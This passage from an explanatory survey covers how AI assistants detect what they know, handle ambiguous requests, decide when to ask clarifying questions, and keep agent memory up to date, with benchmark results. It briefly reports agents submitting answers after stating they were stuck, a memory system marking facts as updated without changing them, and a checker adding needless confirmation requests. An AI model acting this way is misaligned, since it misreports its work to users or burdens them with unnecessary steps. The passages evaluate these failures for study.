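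The method then works as follows:

1. In each layer, GRADE records the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing the question, and the gradient for one set of weights.
2. It estimates how many independent directions the gradient and the activations each occupy. If the strengths of these directions, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ, the version that runs before the answer uses the "stable rank", (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / λ₁.
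3. It divides the gradient's stable rank by that of the activations.
4. A small classifier receives the ratios from all the layers and predicts whether the model can answer correctly.

For example, a gradient with strengths 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 8/4 = 2. If the activations have four equally strong directions, their stable rank is 4, and the ratio of the two ranks is 2/4 = 0.5. Using this ratio reduces the effect of the question's length, since a longer question tends to increase both ranks.

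To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and labelled the question answerable if enough were correct. They tested three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On two sets of factual questions, the version that runs before the answer had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for a classifier trained on activations alone. The version that runs afterwards did better on a set of hard mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. GRADE's accuracy also changed less when another model reworded the questions, although this test used only questions where rewording didn't change whether the model's answer was correct.

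Wang and colleagues interpret the ratio as a measure of how much knowledge the model would need to update. This interpretation is plausible but unproven, because neither target is the correct answer. The ratios themselves did not clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the classifier relied on how they changed from layer to layer. The classifier's labels are based only on whether answers were right, so a model that knows the relevant mathematics but makes an arithmetic error would count as lacking knowledge. Like the probes described earlier, the method needs access to the model's internals.

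## Ambiguity

A model can have every relevant fact and still give the wrong answer because it misinterprets the question. A text is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers or actions. Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Book me on the eight o'clock train to Porto." The request is ambiguous on a weekday with trains at 08:00 and 20:00, but clear on a Sunday with only the evening train.

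*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines ambiguity for requests to write a program. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, A and B, that require different outputs for some input x, written F_A(x) ≠ F_B(x). For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3) or dropping every number that repeats (1, 3).

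Ambiguity has three close neighbours, which need different remedies:

| Problem | Ana's request | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "the eight o'clock train", when there are two | which train she means |
| Vagueness | "a cheap hotel" | a price limit, if some hotels are borderline |
| Missing information | "book my flight", with no passport number on file | the number |
| The model's own uncertainty | "When does the cathedral open?" | looking up the answer |

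Yang and colleagues count vagueness and missing details as ambiguity. One of their original tasks is to find the product of a number's odd digits, which is 15 (3 × 5) for 3526. The "ambiguous" version is to find the product of "the digits", which is 180. Most readers would see only one meaning in that version, so it is a clear request for the wrong thing, and no detector could reasonably flag it. All studies that create ambiguity by deleting details risk producing requests like this.

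### Comparing several readings

The main detection operator has four steps:

1. A language model interprets the same text several times, in a form that a program can compare.
2. A program tests whether the interpretations are equivalent.
3. If they are not, it finds a witness, which here is a case on which they differ.
4. The user decides what should happen in that case.

Semantic entropy and Amazon's "translation ambiguous" verdict rely on the same kind of comparison. VERIMED, the program that Hall and Eiers built to audit requirements for a haemodialysis machine, adds a witness, which is a situation where one translation of a requirement holds and another doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement into logic five times, with a high level of randomness. For two translations A and B and background facts C, a solver looks for a situation that satisfies C ∧ A ∧ ¬B, then for one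 that satisfies C ∧ B ∧ ¬A. If neither exists, the translations are equivalent.

One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C". Hall and Eiers use it to illustrate three possible readings:

| Reading | 33°C | 36°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 33 < T ≤ 40 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

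The solver returns 33°C and 40°C as witnesses. Without reading any formulas, an engineer could say whether the machine may run at exactly 33°C. In VERIMED, however, the language model uses the witnesses to rewrite the requirement, and the user reviews the result. Here the model added the word "inclusive".

Whether a range includes its endpoints matters more where two ranges meet. One rule sets a limit of 0.2 mL of air in the blood at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets a limit of 0.3 mL at "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200 mL/min, two limits apply at that flow, and if neither does, none applies. The rewritten rules assign 200 mL/min to the lower range.

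VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). After the model rewrote those 12, five new translations of each one agreed on a single reading.

Convergence does not show that the model chose the reading the engineers intended. One of the 12 requires a pump to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version requires "exactly the set rate" and no longer mentions volume, so the translations agree, but probably on a different requirement from the original.

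### Does disagreement mean ambiguity?

VERIMED flags a requirement as ambiguous when its translations differ, but translations of an unambiguous requirement can also differ if the model translates inconsistently. In another flagged requirement, the software must "put the machine in bypass" and sound an alarm. The rewritten version replaces the quoted phrase with "activate bypass mode", which means the same to a reader. The model had probably used different variables for the same thing.

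Some of the counts also suggest a problem with the comparison. Hall and Eiers report 14 distinct readings of the anticoagulant requirement from five translations. They also report that just 44% of pairs of formulas agreed before the rewriting, although 52 of the 64 requirements showed no disagreement. One possible explanation is that when a translation contained several formulas, VERIMED compared them separately. A rule with two consequences could then look ambiguous even if all five translations were the same. Hall and Eiers did not have people label the requirements as ambiguous or clear, so the test's precision and recall are unknown.

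Yang and colleagues ran a larger check, using a language model to make clear programming tasks ambiguous. People reviewed 1,312 of the results. Several models then wrote five programs for each version. On one set of 164 tasks, pairs of GPT-4 programs gave different test results 14% of the time when the task was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 7% and 17%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

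Programs written by the same model disagreed more often on ambiguous tasks, but they also disagreed on clear ones, where programming mistakes can cause conflicts. Most pairs agreed even when the task was ambiguous. If a model always takes "eight o'clock" to mean the morning, its programs will agree on that point, just as they will when it repeats the same error. When the programs came from different models, 31% of pairs conflicted on clear tasks and 36% on ambiguous ones, so this comparison did not separate the tasks well either.

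Asking a model directly whether a task was ambiguous worked poorly too. Precision was around 50%. Each comparison had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous tasks, so a model could get the same precision by calling every task ambiguous. Claude 3.5 nearly did this. It often flagged more than 96% of the ambiguous tasks, and about half of its flags were wrong.

A model's internal activations may reveal ambiguity even when its answers agree. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. Probes on only a few of the model's neurons did about as well as probes on all of them, and they also worked on questions from a different dataset. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), probes on the activations at a sentence's last noun were 83% accurate in Llama 3 and 93% accurate in Gemma by the sixth layer. These results suggest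 that models can represent an ambiguity without mentioning it. But the probes could partly be detecting the typical wording of ambiguous test questions, and neither result shows that they can identify which ambiguities would change an answer.

### Agents that repair questions

Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, define both terms using an "oracle", an ideal answerer that knows everything up to the present and is always right. A question is incomplete if the oracle gives no answer, and ambiguous if it gives more than one. In their example, child X is 4 feet tall and child Y's height is the square root of that. Four has two square roots, +2 and −2, but the oracle knows that heights are positive and returns only +2, so the question is not ambiguous.

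The definition is neat but too broad. It also covers "Name a city in Portugal", which has many right answers but only one meaning, and questions about next year's weather, which the oracle could not answer however completely Ana phrased them.

No such oracle exists, so Naik and colleagues use language-model agents instead. The first agent labels a question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal. If the question is incomplete or ambiguous, the second agent rewrites it using the available context or, if it can't, asks the user for clarification. A separate model then answers. They tested this on 600 conversations from six datasets, using the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the questions.

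The agents helped most where questions lacked context. On doctor-patient conversations, accuracy after three turns was 26% without the agents, 50% with agents based on GPT-3.5 and 66% with agents based on Llama 4 Scout. On SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a relevant passage with each question, the agents lowered first-turn accuracy from 92% to 71% with GPT-3.5 and 75% with Llama 4 Scout.

The labels were often wrong. The GPT-3.5 agent labelled 73% of the SQuAD questions incomplete. The two versions labelled only 4% and 7% of questions as ambiguous in a dataset chosen for ambiguity. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from rewriting questions with more context, regardless of what was wrong with them. Naik and colleagues suggest replacing the first agent with a purpose-built classifier.

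### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents ask for help by adding "blockers" (ambiguous, missing or contradictory information) to 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks.

Many blockers appear only once the agent starts work. A request for a school's "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar columns. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had just the task descriptions.

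The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing detail if the question targets one. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues calculate two quantities:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions
- recall = blockers the agent asked about / all blockers

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall into an F1, which penalises needless questions. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

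In the results from April 2026, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Each cell gives the result for the database tasks first and the programming tasks second.

| Model | Solved with all details supplied | Solved when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
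| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

The agents thus asked about between 14% and 61% of the blockers. Success rates were lower still because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.0 to 1.5 questions per task, although the average task had nearly four blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four, but it sometimes submitted an answer even after stating that it was stuck.

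Newer models do far better. As of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had solved 79.7% of tasks on the leaderboard run by Trinh and colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.2 had solved 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% there, compared with 24% in the original results, so some of the rise since April probably comes from changes in how the test is run. Even so, the leaderboard's best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

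Instructions also make a large difference. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. With a question tool and firm instructions to ask, Codex reached 53% but Claude Code only 15%. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code.

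Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so an agent that always asks something has an advantage. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions in these tasks, but it does not measure how often an agent would ask questions when a request is already clear.

### Clarifying questions in software projects

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much asking clarifying questions helps an agent, using 100 projects based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help.

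| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, with 67% of its projects passing every test. Li and colleagues told the agents to ask questions, with no limit or penalty for asking, so the study shows how much answers help rather than whether agents know when to ask.

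Agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. In a separate run, each agent had to explain the requirements after talking to the client. Depending on the model, agents incorrectly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong.

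Without such firm instructions, models often ask too few questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems, an average of 1.65 per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 when it reasoned first. Models noticed missing units fairly often, but none asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie.

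Some of these deletions may not have created any ambiguity. The task in one problem is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. Fang and colleagues deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model's program then produced ABCCBA. But the remaining text still specified the "shortest" palindrome, so the model failed to follow a clear instruction and didn't need to ask for clarification.

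### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that the assistant's preferred reading is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and q the cost of a question in time and attention. Guessing has an expected cost of p × L. If the user's answer always settles the matter, asking costs q, so the assistant should ask when

p × L > q, or p > q / L.

Suppose being asked a question is as bad for Ana as losing £2, and booking the wrong train costs her £80. The assistant should ask if there is more than a 2.5% chance that it has misunderstood her. If she is equally likely to want the morning or evening train, guessing costs £40 on average. If she has taken the morning train on 99 of her last 100 trips, guessing costs about £0.80 on average, so the assistant should not ask.

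An imprecise detector can still be useful. If half of its flags are right and the assistant would guess wrongly in half of the ambiguous cases, each question saves an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × £80 = £20. But if only 5% of requests are ambiguous and the detector flags every request, the average saving falls to 0.05 × 0.5 × £80 = £2, the same as the cost of asking.

The user must also be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions and considers the user's ability to answer separately from how much each missing detail affects success. If Ana can answer with probability a, and the assistant otherwise has to guess, the condition becomes a × p × L > q.

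Scores such as Ask-F1 ignore how bad each mistake or needless question is, because they count every blocker and every needless question equally. So does a reward that Trinh and colleagues used to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for any other, plus a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Training improved both its questions and its success rate, including on the type of task it had not trained on. Without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score when the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a blocker. That threshold would suit a mistake four times as bad as a needless question, but it is far too high for Ana's train, where the mistake is 40 times as bad.

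An assistant can also make a wrong guess easier to undo. If the ticket is refundable, it can book the morning train and tell Ana which one it chose, so she only needs to reply if the choice is wrong.

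## Stale knowledge

An assistant can understand a question correctly and still answer it from a memory that is out of date. A claim is stale if it was true when the assistant stored it but is false when the assistant uses it. Three possible entries in Ana's file show how this differs from an error and from history:

| Entry | In January | In June | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana lives in Leeds", stored in January | true | false | stale |
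| "Ana lives in Leicester", a typing mistake | false | false | error |
| "Ana lived in Leeds in January" | true | true | history |

An erroneous entry is useless, but an assistant may need a stale one again, for example to complete a form that asks for previous addresses. Adding dates to the stale entry turns it into a historical claim, which cannot go out of date.

Knowledge becomes stale when something relevant changes, however much or little time has passed, as Wetzk (2026) argues in *Epi-Logic*. A program that deleted every entry older than a year would delete a person's date of birth, which is still correct, but keep a flight's old departure gate even if the airport changed it an hour ago.

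A model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, is a separate limit. It affects what the model can recall without looking anything up. A model trained last week could still use the Leeds entry if its memory search returns it.

### Why search returns old facts

Agents commonly search their memory by similarity of meaning. The question "Where does Ana live now?" is about as similar to the outdated entry "Ana lives in Leeds" as to the current entry "Ana lives in Bristol", because both entries say where Ana lives and the question names neither city. If the entries' dates are stored in a separate field, the comparison doesn't include them.

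*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. The test uses 892 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed used 424 to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them. A program wrote a sentence for each version of a fact and added the sentences to a memory in chronological order.

Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Taking the two most similar statements and putting the more recent one first raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share reached only 53.3%, because the newest version was often not among the two most similar statements.

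The repair also leaves the old versions in the results. For 97% of the questions, the top five results contained both a current and an outdated version. To find out whether this matters, Murshed gave the top five results to two language models and asked them the questions:

| Memory policy | First result current | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
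|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| The same, reordered by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match the name, keep all versions, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Match the name, keep only the newest version | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two policies returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results below it. Without dates, the readers' accuracy still differed between the two policies by 65.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6. A developer who checked only the first result would see no difference between them.

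Reordering search results by date made Qwen2.5 less accurate than plain search. When Murshed showed the model the same results in reverse order, reordering beat plain search by 13.9 points. This suggests that the model tended to answer from whichever version came last.

Showing the year beside each statement removed most of the problem and adds almost no overhead. But telling a model which statement is newer does not always work. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements and told two Qwen models that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Given the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version took the place of one unrelated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In every new mistake, the model gave the obsolete value.

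These facts were artificial, which probably made the task harder because the obsolete value often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the memory first correctly listed Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then changed the author to Thomas Kyd. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

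### Recognising two versions of one fact

To keep only the newest version, a program must recognise that two statements concern the same fact. This is easy when both contain the same full name. It is harder when the first is about Marcelo Ebrard and the next mentions only "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Murshed tested several methods with full names throughout, and then with short forms in the later statements wherever a name had one:

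| How the program recognises the same fact | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 compares the statements | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling match with the list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| The same, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
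| List with every short form, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect recognition when storing | 97.9% | 82.7% |

With exact matching, the program treated most later statements as new facts and kept the old versions. GLM-4.6 did poorly even with full names, mainly because it did not merge statements that belonged together. Its input usually included the right candidate, but it had no list of names, so the comparison with the other methods is not quite fair.

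Perfect recognition of people did not solve the problem when the program used it only for storing. The memory held the right version, but under a short name, so a similarity search for the full name could miss it. When the program also identified the person in the question, it recovered much of the loss without additional information.

The methods that used a list had an advantage because the list contained exactly the 468 people and organisations in the questions. Expanding it to 2,995 names lowered the result for approximate matching applied only to storage by about 17 points. The test leaves out pronouns, which would make recognition even harder.

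### What memory products do

Several widely used products have some mechanism for replacing old facts. Murshed ran three of them on 150 of the changing facts, with Qwen2.5 14B answering the questions from what each product returned:

| System | Current version first | Old and current versions both in top five | Answers correct | Answers correct, short forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
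| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5 14B | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |

The older release of Mem0 used a language model to compare each new fact with similar stored ones and determine whether to add, update or delete. The newer release only adds facts during normal storage, so old versions accumulate. The older release sometimes marked a memory as updated without changing its text, so the current version came first 91.3% of the time in a test that relied on Mem0's own labels, but only 57.3% of the time when Murshed checked the wording.

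Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the product Zep, keeps superseded facts but marks them as invalid. It marked the old fact in 157 of 179 changes, but its default search ignores these marks. Moving valid facts to the top of the search results raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3% without another language-model call.

LangMem lets a model rewrite its memories. Qwen2.5 mostly replaced old values, while GLM-4.6 often combined old and new values into a short history of the fact. These histories preserved more information but led to more wrong answers from the small model that read them.

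Murshed also rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of answers were correct, a higher share than for any of the products. When Qwen2.5 made them, it also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and the search returned no version of the relevant fact for 13.3% of the questions.

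These results come from 150 facts and a single model answering the questions, so they do not rank the products reliably, and a new release can change them. The order also depends on the kind of conflict. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that on a different test, MemConflict, LangMem answered 50% of the questions about changing facts correctly, compared with 40% for Letta and 12% for Mem0. Averaged over all three kinds of conflict in that test, Letta scored 49%, Mem0 36% and LangMem 28%.

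### Changes that nobody announces

Every new value in StaleBench is stated outright, but people often reveal a change only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and set two conditions for it:

1. Given general knowledge K, a new statement m makes an earlier belief v untenable, written m ⊨_K ¬v.
2. No statement after the original one, including m, explicitly denies or corrects v.

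In a direct conflict, the old and new statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later reports a broken leg, which rules out cycling for now, although the message does not mention the commute.

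The first condition is looser than strict entailment. Someone who signs a lease in Portland may still have a home in Seattle. In another example, Chao and colleagues infer from a remark about dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot that a user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. In such cases, asking the user may be better than changing the record.

Language models wrote 400 of these scenarios, half of each type, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then hid the two relevant conversations in a long history of unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens. Three questions test each scenario. For the cyclist, they might be:

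- Recognising the change: does the user still cycle to work?
- Rejecting a false premise: since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- Applying the change: what would be a good commuting plan for this week?

In the results, the first figure in each cell is for the direct type and the second for the propagated type.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the premise | Applies the change | Overall |
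|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem (prototype) | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, recognised most changes when asked about them directly, but when a question assumed the old situation, it usually accepted that assumption. The three memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that scored 8.7% on its own, so that score, rather than Gemini's, is the right baseline for theirs.

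LightMem's records show that when the new evidence arrived, it retrieved the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those memories needed updating. Both versions then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for old memories about the same attribute and about attributes that the change could affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. CUPMem did much better than the other systems at rejecting false premises, but it often failed to account for a change when responding to an open-ended request.

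One explanation, from Sun and He (2026) in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, is that a draft can rely on an outdated fact without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas, for example, a draft might recommend hikes near Seattle without mentioning the old address. A checker that extracts claims from the draft then has no claim about the address to test. A GPT-5.5 checker of this kind identified 88% to 100% of outdated assumptions on the first two kinds of question but only 38% on open-ended requests.

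The program StateAuditor starts from the memory, lists what has changed about the user, and checks whether the draft fits each current value. It scored 73.6% on STALE when it handled each question separately. A version that saw all three questions together scored 87.9%, but a real assistant would not have that advantage.

The standard version also rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly to add a request for the user to confirm something. A version limited to repairing definite conflicts rewrote only 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

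Scores from different studies of STALE are hard to compare. CUPMem scored 68.0% in the original study and 51.7% in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), where a newer system, StateGraph, scored 52.0%. In *TRACE* (2026), CUPMem scored 81.7% on 20 scenarios of the propagated type.

### Following the consequences

To handle a propagated change, an agent has to identify which memories depend on which. One approach is to record these dependencies in advance, as in the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. The system stores each conclusion with its justifications, meaning the beliefs that support it. When one of those beliefs no longer holds, the system follows the links and withdraws every conclusion left without a valid justification.

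Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to agent memories written in ordinary language. Their example is a hotel that sells out. For Ana, the chain might consist of three memories:

M1 ("Hotel Aurora has a room for Ana's dates") supports M2 ("Hotel Aurora is the best choice for Ana"). M3 ("Ana will stay at Hotel Aurora") uses M2.

The hotel then reports that it is full, and PACMI works through the chain:

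1. A language model compares the report with the stored memories and decides that it updates M1. PACMI marks M1 "superseded".
2. M1 supports M2, so PACMI marks M2 "needs verification". The hotel may no longer be the best choice.
3. M3 used M2, so PACMI marks M3 "historical only". The plan stays on record, but the assistant should not act on it.
4. A fourth memory, "Hotel Aurora serves breakfast from seven", has no link to M1 and stays "active", although it also concerns the hotel.

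For questions about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to a memory's search score if it is active and 0.04 if it needs verification, and subtracts 0.10 if it is historical only and 0.22 if it is superseded. For questions about the past, it favours the older records. PACMI never deletes a memory, which matters because a simpler method in the same study rewrote memories in place and answered only 42% of historical questions correctly.

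The new labels depend only on the type of link. Suppose Ana's employer had already reserved a block of rooms at the hotel, and that reservation also supports M2. Doyle's system would keep M2 because it has a second justification, but PACMI would still downgrade M2 and M3. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* reports that removing StateGraph's check for alternative support raised its rate of wrongly invalidating memories from 5.2% to 21.0%. Removing propagation instead raised the rate of missed invalidations from 10.8% to 58.0%.

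On 300 questions about 100 constructed cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole difference came from the 100 questions with an outdated premise, and much of it was due to a separate step that checks questions for such premises. Without that step, errors on these questions rose from 3 to 50. Without propagation, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the search returned five results, so the answering model usually received the new information even without propagation.

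Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, and every case had the same chain of three memories. The study therefore shows what an agent could do with a correct record of dependencies, but not whether it could build one.

*MEME* (2026) tests that harder task. Its conversations state the dependencies explicitly, for example that a user will switch to a named medicine if diagnosed with high blood pressure. When the user later reports the diagnosis, the system has to work out the current medicine. In other cases, no rule gives a new value, and the system should answer that the old one is now uncertain. Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 3% on the first kind of question and 2% on the second.

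The best result came from giving Claude Opus 4.7 a single text file to maintain. The model wrote each dependency beside the fact, and after each change it looked for dependent entries and updated them. On a subset of 20 conversations, this raised the scores to 32% and 60%, at about 23 times the cost. Using the same model barely improved Mem0 or Graphiti, which break conversations into short facts and lose the conditions that connect them.

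### When the newest statement is wrong

If two statements give different values for the same fact, the simplest rule is to believe the newer one, which works well on some tests. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for this rule on simple updates from MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tests, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote the rule as an ordinary program, which answered 80.25% of the questions in the collection's section on conflicts.

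Some of the remaining errors were in the test. In one list, "The capital of India is Grosseto" replaces "The capital of India is New Delhi", but the answer key still expects New Delhi. The high scores are also partly due to the test's design, which defines the newest statement as correct, a rule that real updates don't always follow.

**Old news that arrives late.** Suppose Ana's former bank sends her a letter in June that still gives the Leeds address. A program that keeps whatever arrived last would move her back to Leeds. Murshed simulated late arrivals by storing the final version of half the facts before the version it replaced, and separately scrambled the dates:

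| Rule, with exact name matching | Normal conditions | Half the facts out of order | Dates scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last statement to arrive | 97.2% | 48.6% | 97.2% |
| Keep the statement with the latest date | 97.2% | 97.2% | 48.8% |

Each rule fails when the information it relies on is wrong. The first rule's failure is especially hard to detect because the rule deletes the correct version, which leaves a single wrong fact in memory and no contradiction. The date used must also be the date the fact became true. The bank's letter is dated June, so sorting by that date would give the wrong address too.

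**Temporary changes.** If Ana mentions that she is staying with her sister in Cardiff this week, the assistant should not overwrite her home address in Bristol. She may never announce her return, so the assistant needs to keep the Bristol entry and store an end date for the Cardiff stay. Similarly, the cyclist with the broken leg may resume the old commute after a few months. In *EvalMem* (2026), seven memory systems did worst on cases where a fact changed and then changed back, and about half of their answers gave the wrong one of the two states.

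The newest statement may not come from the most reliable source. If a conference website gives 4 May as the opening day and a colleague later says 5 May, an agent that believes the newest statement trusts the colleague over the organiser. *StateFuse* (2026) compared agents that kept only the latest entry with agents that kept conflicting entries visible. Both could verify information before acting, but an agent that has discarded one entry sees no conflict to verify. The agents that kept only the latest entry succeeded in 60% of cases and acted confidently on wrong information in the other 40%, while those that kept the conflict visible always succeeded.

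Abstaining at every conflict lowers accuracy when the newest statement is usually right. The same study found that cautious abstention reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 64.9% on 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench. If an assistant can check the conference website again, doing so is better than abstaining or guessing.

It can do this only if its memory still contains both dates. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) measured how often four products preserved a conflict in full in the memories they extracted. Letta did so in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

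## Records that fall out of step

An agent can keep its own memory up to date and still disagree with another agent whose records ought to match. Staleness is a relation between one record and the world, and synchronisation failure is a relation between two records. Either can occur without the other. Suppose Ana has raised her budget from £900 to £1,200:

| Planner's record | Payments agent's record | Do they match? | Are they up to date? |
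|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200 | £1,200 | yes | both |
| £900 | £900 | yes | neither |
| £1,200 | £900 | no | only the planner's |
| "Ana lands at 23:30" | "The hotel desk closes at 23:00" | no | both |

In the second row, the agents' records match but are out of date, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. In the last row, both records are current and true, but neither agent has enough information to tell that the desk will be closed when Ana arrives. This counts as a synchronisation failure only if both agents are supposed to hold her travel details.

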